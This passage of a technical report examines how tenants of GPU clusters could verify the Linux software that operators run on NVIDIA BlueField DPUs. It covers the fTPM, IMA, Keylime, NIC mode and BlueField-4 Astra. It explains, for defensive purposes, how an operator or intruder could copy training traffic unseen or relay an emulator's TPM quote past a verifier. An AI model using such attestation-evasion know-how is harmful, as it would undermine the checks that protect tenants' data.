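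Argus uses the DPU's access to the server's memory to search for intruders. A modified version could search for encryption keys instead. Encrypting traffic at the endpoints would then be much less useful, because the operator could read the keys before they protected anything.

NVIDIA supplies HBN and Argus, but a tenant can't confirm that the operator runs NVIDIA's versions. The framework gets its service packages from an address in the operator's settings file. That address normally points to NVIDIA's registry, but NVIDIA notes that developers can change it to another registry. None of the 11 measurements is described as covering the address, the packages or the containers.

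### Whom "zero trust" protects

The guide uses the card's Zero Trust mode, a name that could easily mislead a tenant. NVIDIA explains that this design treats the server as untrusted and uses the DPU as a barrier between the server and the data-center network. In a rented bare-metal server, the untrusted party is therefore the tenant.

Zero Trust mode gives the tenant no protection from the operator. It arguably leaves the tenant slightly worse off, because the tenant cannot use the card's management functions to look for suspicious rules or programs, though a careful operator could have hidden them.

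Redfish access also matters more in this mode because the framework installs the Arm software through the BMCs. In its guide, NVIDIA tells the operator to set the same BMC root password on every DPU the framework manages. Anyone who learns that password and can reach the management network can change the Arm software on all of them.

### Why operators want this control

Operators have good reasons to choose the Arm software themselves. A tenant of a bare-metal server has full control of its operating system and could turn off any firewall or monitoring program the operator installed there. The operator can instead run these functions on the DPU, where the tenant can't reach them. Without the DPU, the operator would have to enforce its rules in the network switches, where activity inside the server isn't visible.

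Operators also need to fix security holes quickly. If NVIDIA had to approve every Linux image, an operator would have to wait for approval before patching a serious kernel flaw. A cloud company may also want its own distribution on the DPUs, so that one team can maintain the same system everywhere.

An operator can improve security by using its own keys. The original db accepts any boot loader that Microsoft has signed for Linux systems, which includes loaders from many companies. An operator that replaces the certificates can restrict its DPUs to the kernels it built. NVIDIA lists independence from itself and Microsoft as an advantage of this approach, and makes users "solely responsible" for managing their boot images and keys in its secure boot instructions. This division of labor is reasonable, but it means NVIDIA isn't vouching for the Linux system.

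An operator can keep the right to change the Arm software and still give its tenants evidence of which software is running. A detailed list could help attackers find unpatched software or reveal how the operator's network works. To limit these risks, the operator could give the details to an independent inspector under a confidentiality agreement, and the tenant could receive only the inspector's verdict.

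### A compromise after boot

An honest operator may also lose control of a DPU. Someone might exploit a bug in a network service, steal the BMC password, or insert malicious code into a container update. HBN is an obvious target because it processes routing information received from other machines.

If the intruder becomes an administrator on the Arm system, they can do what the extra program did in the two-DPU example, and the measurements will still match NVIDIA's values.

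UEFI Secure Boot makes some attacks harder and also activates a Linux feature called lockdown, which stops even an administrator from changing the running kernel in certain ways. Lockdown once blocked one of NVIDIA's tools for accessing the card's registers. But it doesn't stop an administrator from starting programs or writing switch rules, which is all an intruder needs to copy traffic.

How far an intruder can get beyond Linux depends on the target:

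- ATF and UEFI in storage. An administrator can write to the boot partitions, but the card should start only versions that NVIDIA signed. An intruder could install an old version with a known flaw if the rollback counters allow it. Index 4 would then change at the next restart, so a verifier could notice.
- BL31 in memory. A bug in BL31 would give the intruder more power than the Linux kernel has. The hash at index 4 would still describe the clean version from the last boot.
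- The BMC. Since version 4.15.0 of the BlueField software, NVIDIA has let "trusted" Arm systems update the BMC's firmware without a stored password. Removing the password from the process is an improvement, but an intruder who controls such a system might be able to start an update too. The BMC's security chip should still refuse firmware without a valid signature.
- The PSC. It is a separate processor with its own firmware, and Linux shouldn't be able to read its signing key. If this separation holds, an intruder can't forge measurements, and doesn't need to.

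An operator may also be able to change running software through the hardware debugging interface for a BlueField card's Arm cores, which a developer can reach over USB or from the server. Debuggers of this kind can usually stop a processor and change its memory. NVIDIA's overview of the interface doesn't specify whether production cards lock it. If they don't, an operator could modify the kernel or a network service without leaving a trace on the disk.

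Restarting the card removes code that exists only in memory. It doesn't remove a program that the intruder saved in the root file system, because UEFI starts the same Linux system again, and Linux starts the program. A verifier that asks for a restart to get new measurements receives a recent signature and the same 11 values, but the intruder's program is running again a minute later.

To remove the program reliably, the operator has to reinstall the Arm system from a clean image. The operator should do this through the BMC, because the compromised Linux system could interfere with the installation. NVIDIA's firmware-only bundle isn't enough, because it doesn't change the Arm operating system or DOCA. The update would succeed and the firmware hashes would be correct, but the program would still be on the card.

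## Measuring the Arm operating system or doing without it

NVIDIA's signed measurements probably cover only what runs before Linux starts, so a verifier needs a second source of measurements on the card to identify which Linux system a BlueField runs. Without one, the operator can publish the system it installs or keep Linux off the card.

### A TPM in software

A trusted platform module (TPM) keeps a record of what a computer has started. It does this in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a PCR, which means that the TPM joins a new measurement to the old value and stores the hash of both:

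```
new PCR = H( old PCR || measurement )
```

The result depends on every measurement and on their order, so malware that starts late can't erase the earlier entries. On request, the TPM signs the register values together with a nonce, producing a message called a quote. The verifier also receives a log of the individual measurements, repeats the calculation and checks that the results match the signed values.

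For the BlueField-3, NVIDIA offers a firmware TPM (fTPM), a program that does the job of a TPM without a separate chip. According to NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE*, it runs on the Arm cores inside OP-TEE, a small open-source operating system in a protected part of memory, separate from Linux. The operator has to turn on OP-TEE in each card's UEFI menu.

A TPM must keep its keys across restarts. The fTPM stores them in a 4-megabyte area of the card's flash that accepts only authenticated writes and detects replays of old data. NVIDIA programs the secret for this into the card during manufacture. But OP-TEE has no driver for the flash, so all its reads and writes to the flash pass through Linux and a helper program called tee-supplicant.

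Much like the BMC with SPDM evidence, Linux can't forge the quotes it carries, but it can stop carrying them. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide *OP-TEE/fTPM* shows that even a simple request for random numbers fails after someone has killed tee-supplicant. A verifier should therefore treat a missing quote as a failed check.

### Is the fTPM ready for use?

In version 4.7.0 of the BlueField software, from May 2024, NVIDIA offered the fTPM "only at beta level". It said it had signed the fTPM program with a development key and warned against using the feature in an operational environment. Anyone with that key could presumably sign a fake fTPM that reports whatever its author chooses. The risk may have been smaller in practice, because the card's secure boot should check the OP-TEE file that contains the fTPM.

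NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes In This Version*, for release 4.9.2, lists the development key among the problems fixed. The entry repeats the old warning but doesn't describe what changed. The fTPM page that NVIDIA updated for DOCA 3.0.0 in July 2025 no longer includes the warning. That page limits support to Ubuntu 22.04 and Oracle Linux, although the installation file for release 4.14 contains Ubuntu 24.04.

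NVIDIA records no change to the fTPM page in the later releases, versions 4.13 to 4.15, which cover October 2025 to May 2026. The 4.14 guide has no fTPM page in its table of contents and no fTPM entry among its bug fixes. But NVIDIA's *Miscellaneous (Runtime)* still listed the page in September 2026, so the feature hasn't been dropped.

The fTPM has most likely had a production signature since 4.9.2. But an undated copy of the page with the warning is still online, so an operator should ask NVIDIA to confirm the status of the release it plans to use.

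### What measured boot and IMA would add

The fTPM only stores measurements. In a measured boot, UEFI and the later boot stages would supply them, but NVIDIA's fTPM pages don't describe this for the BlueField. The pages say that the fTPM runs only when user programs send it commands, but also that building it into OP-TEE makes it accessible early in boot.

If nothing uses the fTPM before Linux starts, a modified kernel could record the hash of a clean kernel instead of its own. A developer can check for earlier measurements by looking for the boot log, which Linux normally makes available as `binary_bios_measurements`. If the file is missing, the card probably has no measured boot for its Linux system.

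The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux, continues the record after boot. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes it as measured boot for a system that is already running. Before Linux runs a program or loads a driver, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a PCR. A policy determines which files it covers.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) uses IMA with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, so that a tenant can keep checking a rented server. The verifier, which the tenant can run outside the cloud, regularly compares the IMA record with a list of acceptable hashes. The same arrangement on a DPU would let a tenant check the operator's software while a training job runs.

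In the example of the two DPUs, IMA would catch the operator's extra program. The program's unknown hash would appear in the second card's log as soon as it started, without a restart. But the operator could copy the same traffic without adding a program, by using the tools for configuring the virtual switch that the standard image already includes. IMA hashes those tools but not the commands an administrator types. A trustworthy image would therefore have to prevent administrators from logging in and changing the switch rules by hand.

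IMA also causes false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime in which unexpected operating system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation. To prevent this, an operator with thousands of DPUs would have to give the verifier new hashes before every security patch, including urgent ones. The same experiments also found five weaknesses that an attacker could use to avoid detection.

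The fTPM may also start too late for IMA, which normally looks for a TPM while the kernel is starting. In NVIDIA's examples, the fTPM driver is a module that Linux loads separately, and tee-supplicant is an ordinary program that starts even later. If IMA finds no TPM, it keeps a log without extending a PCR, and an intruder who controls the kernel can rewrite that log. Before building anything on the fTPM, a developer should check the kernel's startup messages to see whether IMA found it.

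### Proving that the fTPM is on the right chip

The verifier also has to know whose key signed the quote. According to SUSE's guide to Keylime, a TPM normally has an endorsement key from manufacture, with a certificate that lets others recognize a genuine TPM. A separate attestation key signs the quotes.

NVIDIA's fTPM pages for the BlueField-3 mention no endorsement certificate and no link to the PSC. The fTPM's key isn't among the card's 11 measurements, and the BMC's attestation targets don't include a TPM. A verifier therefore can't tell from the documented evidence whether an fTPM quote came from the chip whose DICE certificates it checked.

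Suppose the verifier expects three components with the measurements 25, 40 and 30. In this toy version, the TPM extends a register by multiplying the old value by 7, adding the measurement and keeping the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0. The operator has replaced the kernel on the BlueField, and runs a free TPM emulator on a laptop:

| | Expected system | BlueField with the operator's kernel | Emulator on the laptop |
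|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of shim | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Register afterwards | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Measurement of GRUB | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Register afterwards | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Measurement of the kernel | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Final register | 20 | 21 | 20 |

The operator types the three expected measurements into the emulator, which signs the value 20 and the verifier's nonce. The operator sends this quote together with genuine evidence from the BlueField's PSC. Both signatures are valid and every value matches, but the training traffic passes through a card with a modified kernel. The verifier's only basis for believing that the emulator's key belongs to the card is the operator's claim.

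An endorsement certificate from NVIDIA would rule out the laptop, but the operator could still relay the quote from a second genuine BlueField running clean software. The verifier therefore needs a signed statement that this fTPM key and this device key belong to the same chip.

NVIDIA could supply that statement by putting both keys in one certificate during manufacture. Alternatively, the PSC could report a hash of the fTPM's public key as a twelfth measurement, which seems the simplest option for verifiers because they already check the signature on the PSC's measurements. OP-TEE could also become another DICE layer, with a key certified by the layer below. The operator can't make any of these changes alone. Sending the hash of the fTPM's key to the PSC as a nonce wouldn't work either, because the PSC signs any nonce it receives.

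*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design in which software in a protected virtual machine puts the GPU's attestation report inside the Intel processor's signed quote. The quote also includes a measurement of the software that collected the report, which gives the verifier some reason to believe that the report and the quote belong together. On a BlueField, the same nesting would put genuine PSC evidence inside a quote that might come from an emulator.

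NVIDIA has dealt with part of this problem on its Jetson computers, which are used in robots and similar machines. They also have an fTPM in OP-TEE, which NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes. Derbados says in the NVIDIA forum discussion *Step-by-Step Guide to Implementing fTPM Provisioning on Jetson AGX Orin* that this documentation covers how to give the fTPM an endorsement key and the seed from which the key is derived.

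Until the BlueField has something similar, an inspector could make the link by hand. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (2019) includes a registry that records which TPM belongs to which server. An inspector could start each card from a trusted image, read the fTPM's public key and record it next to the card's L4 key. Later quotes that verify under that key would be meaningful, as long as nobody can extract the matching private key. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the fTPM's keys survive a firmware update, so the inspector might have to repeat this after each update.

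An honest operator can do the same for its own cards. It doesn't need to convince anyone else, and IMA could warn the operator about an intruder on a DPU.

### NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches

NVIDIA already measures an operating system on some of its other network equipment. InfiniBand is a type of network common in training clusters, and NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches run a Linux-based system called NVOS. NVIDIA's *TPM* describes how these switches record their boot process:

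| Register | What it covers | What takes the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | UEFI firmware | UEFI |
| PCR 4 | Shim, GRUB and the kernel | UEFI measures shim, shim measures GRUB, GRUB measures the kernel |
| PCR 7 | Certificates used to verify the boot components | UEFI and shim |

The standard Ubuntu image on a BlueField uses the same boot stages. If the BlueField recorded them in this way, a new kernel would change PCR 4, and booting a kernel signed with the operator's own key would change PCR 7. The BlueField's current measurements probably don't change when it boots an operator-signed kernel.

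The switch also has commands for the rest of the procedure, documented in NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*. An administrator can request a quote with a nonce of up to 64 bytes, then export the quote, the boot log and a certificate for the TPM's attestation key. The owner can also install its own attestation certificate. For its switch trays, NVIDIA documents a certificate chain from the TPM to NVIDIA's root, so an outsider can identify the TPM without relying on the operator.

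This is easier on a switch because NVIDIA supplies the operating system and knows what the hashes should be. On a BlueField, NVIDIA could provide the measurements and let each operator publish the expected values. However, even the switch's PCR 4 stops at the kernel. An extra program in the file system wouldn't change any of these three registers.

Routing rules are a problem on NVIDIA's GPU servers too. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines servers where several tenants share NVSwitch, the switch chips that connect the GPUs. A tenant can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, but it can't tie the operator's switch-control program, that program's configuration or the routing tables to the attestation evidence.

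### Certificates in customer slots

BlueField-3 lets a customer store its own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that develops the Caliptra root of trust, gives a step-by-step procedure for doing this on Caliptra. The device sends a signed certificate request. The owner checks it, issues a certificate for one of the device's keys, writes the chain into slot 2 with the SPDM command SET_CERTIFICATE, and reads the slot back to confirm the result.

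NVIDIA's list of supported SPDM commands for its cards doesn't include SET_CERTIFICATE, so an operator would need another procedure from NVIDIA to install a new certificate chain. The Redfish interface also reads only slot 0, so collecting the new chain would take extra work.

A filled certificate slot is useful for inventory. An inspector could certify each card after examining it, and anyone who trusts the inspector could later recognize the same chip without a separate list. However, the certificate provides no evidence about Linux, because it stays valid whatever kernel the operator installs.

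### Published operator images

An operator could publish its DPU image with the source code and build instructions. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it and get the same bytes. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* recommends that the software involved in attestation be open, simple and ideally built deterministically. An inspector could then search the source for code that copies traffic and confirm that building it produces the published hash.

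The hash of an installation file doesn't fully determine the installed system, because NVIDIA's installer also accepts an optional configuration file, bf.cfg, which operators use to customize the installation. Two cards installed from the same image can therefore have different software settings. The operator would have to publish the configuration too, with passwords and other secrets removed.

A read-only file system would make this easier. The Linux feature dm-verity checks each block of such a file system against a tree of hashes. The hash at the top of the tree covers every file, so if measured boot recorded it, the verifier could check the whole file system with a single comparison. Updates would replace the complete image, and the operator could keep card-specific settings on a separate partition that can't contain programs.

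Without a trustworthy measurement, the published hash is only the operator's promise about what the cards run, which a tenant can write into its contract. An inspector can also copy the storage from a random sample of cards and compare it with the image. This can catch careless or widespread changes, but an operator that learns of the visit in time can reinstall the clean image, and a change in memory leaves no trace in storage.

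### Turning the Arm system off

A BlueField-3 in NIC mode avoids most of these difficulties because its Arm cores are inactive. NVIDIA says this mode also reduces power consumption, improves network performance and uses less of the server's memory.

The Arm firmware remains, however. NVIDIA's *NIC Mode Installation* lists ATF and UEFI among the components to update on a card in NIC mode, and an administrator can switch the card back to DPU mode from the Arm-side UEFI menu. NVIDIA's *Unsupported Functionalities* says that an "Enhanced NIC mode" replaced the original NIC mode as of firmware 32.38.1002 and requires the `EXP_ROM_UEFI_ARM_ENABLE` setting. "Inactive" therefore seems to mean that the cores run no Linux in normal operation but still execute some firmware at startup, so a verifier should keep checking the Arm firmware hash at index 4.

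The mode is easy to change, and the operator always has a way to do it:

| Where the command comes from | DPU to NIC mode | NIC to DPU mode | Can someone block this route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's command line or UEFI menu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linux on the Arm cores | Yes | No, Linux isn't running | No |
| UEFI menu on the Arm side | Yes | Yes | No |
| The card's BMC, through Redfish | Yes | Yes | No |
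| The server's BMC | Yes | Yes | No |

A mode change takes effect only after the Arm and NIC components are reset, and NVIDIA recommends a power cycle. If the change is made through Redfish, the Arm side has to restart twice. A tenant with a running job would probably notice the interruption, but an inspector who checks the mode in the morning wouldn't notice if the operator switched it at night.

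Administrators can read the mode from the server or through either BMC, but none of these answers carries a signature. A tenant that controls the whole server can run the query itself:

```
mlxconfig -d /dev/mst/<device> q INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE
```

The answer `DISABLED(1)` means NIC mode. This is better evidence than the BMC's report because the operator's management software isn't involved and the PSC has measured the card's NIC firmware. The first answer may reflect a setting that hasn't taken effect, so the tenant should restart the server and repeat the query before relying on it. A tenant in a virtual machine usually can't run such a query.

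The published list of 11 measurements has no entry for the card's operating mode. NVIDIA added a measurement index for NIC mode in version 4.16.0, but without a description, a verifier can't tell whether it reports the active mode. A developer with that version could check by switching a test card between modes and comparing the measurements. If one entry reliably identifies NIC mode, a remote inspector would have signed evidence that the card last started without the operator's Linux system.

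A plain ConnectX card avoids this problem because it has no Arm operating system to turn on. The verifier can identify the model from the card's signed PCI identifiers. The card's measurements still omit some things, including the switch rules and the programs on the Data Path Accelerator, but the verifier has much less software to worry about.

With either choice, the operator gives up the DPU's firewall, monitoring and tenant isolation on that connection. This may be acceptable on the network between GPUs, where clusters often use SuperNICs that ship in NIC mode. According to NVIDIA, cloud providers use BlueField DPUs mainly on the separate network that connects users and applications to the cluster. Model weights on their way to storage might still pass through a DPU even if the gradients don't.

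### BlueField-4 and Astra

NVIDIA's newer design, Astra, puts the Arm software back in control of the network between GPUs. NVIDIA announced this architecture in January 2026 for BlueField-4, the successor to BlueField-3. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 compute tray, dedicated links connect the BlueField-4 to the ConnectX-9 cards that carry the GPU traffic. The provider's software on the BlueField-4's Arm cores configures and monitors those cards, and the cards' hardware enforces the software's rules.

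NVIDIA writes that, for the first time, the DPU "controls all network I/O to and from the ...". Tenants can send data through the ConnectX-9 cards but cannot access their management functions. This protects the operator, because a hostile tenant cannot change the network rules, but it also prevents a tenant that distrusts the operator from inspecting those rules from its own server. Even if a ConnectX-9's firmware hashes all match their expected values, the card may be controlled by a Linux system that nobody has attested.

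According to NVIDIA's data sheet, Astra is available only on select Rubin platforms, so some BlueField-4 installations won't have it. In other servers, a ConnectX card may still operate independently of a DPU.

The BlueField-4 also has secure boot and device attestation through SPDM 1.1, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU*. But version 6.0 of NVIDIA's attestation guide doesn't list the BlueField-4 among the devices that support SPDM over MCTP. Without a public measurement list, an outsider can't tell whether NVIDIA has extended attestation to the Arm operating system. Buyers should ask NVIDIA before they commit to the design, since the Linux system will control more of the cluster than it does on a BlueField-3.

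### Research on trusted network cards

Academic designs would give tenants stronger guarantees, but they need different hardware. *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) proposes a programmable network card whose hardware isolates each network function from other applications and from the data-center provider, so a tenant could run a function on the operator's card without giving the operator access to it. An operator can't add this isolation to a BlueField-3 with a Linux update.

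*TNIC* (2025) describes a card that attests individual messages. Its small attestation unit authenticates each message together with a counter, so the receiver can detect forgeries and replays. The prototype runs on reprogrammable Alveo U280 cards with 100-gigabit links. Moving data to and from the card takes 16 microseconds, about 70 percent of the time for one attestation, so the total is roughly 23 microseconds. The design protects messages between servers without requiring trust in a large operating system, but it wouldn't show what Linux on a DPU is doing.

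Nobody seems to have published a study of attesting the Linux system on a BlueField from outside. The parts exist separately, and a test with one card, the fTPM and Keylime would show whether they work together.

### Encrypting the traffic

End-to-end encryption reduces how much a tenant needs to know about the DPU, as long as the DPU can't access the keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential computing protects data inside a server by encrypting virtual machine memory, the PCI Express link between processor and GPU, and the NVLink connections between GPUs. This protection doesn't automatically cover traffic between servers, so the tenant has to confirm that its training software encrypts that traffic too, and measure how much the encryption slows training.

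### The options for each party

| Option | Tenant | Operator | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fTPM with IMA | Gains little, since the quote could come from an emulator | Can monitor its own cards for intruders | Has to record each fTPM's key on site |
| fTPM tied to the DICE identity, with measured boot and IMA | Could check the Arm software during a job | Has to publish hashes before each update, and needs NVIDIA's help | Could check remotely after reviewing the image |
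| Certificate in a customer slot | Can recognize the same card later | Can mark cards as its own | Can mark cards it has examined |
| Reproducible image with published hashes | Gets a promise it can put in a contract | Reveals its software and gives up undocumented changes | Can review the source and compare sampled cards |
| BlueField-3 in NIC mode | Can read the mode if it controls the server | Loses the DPU's services, but can switch back | Needs a signed measurement of the mode, or repeated visits |
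| ConnectX card outside an Astra system | Has no Arm operating system to check on that card | Has to isolate tenants by other means | Has to confirm that no DPU carries the same traffic |
| End-to-end encryption | Keeps data secret from the DPU, at some cost in speed | Can no longer inspect the traffic's content | Has to check the servers' software and keys |
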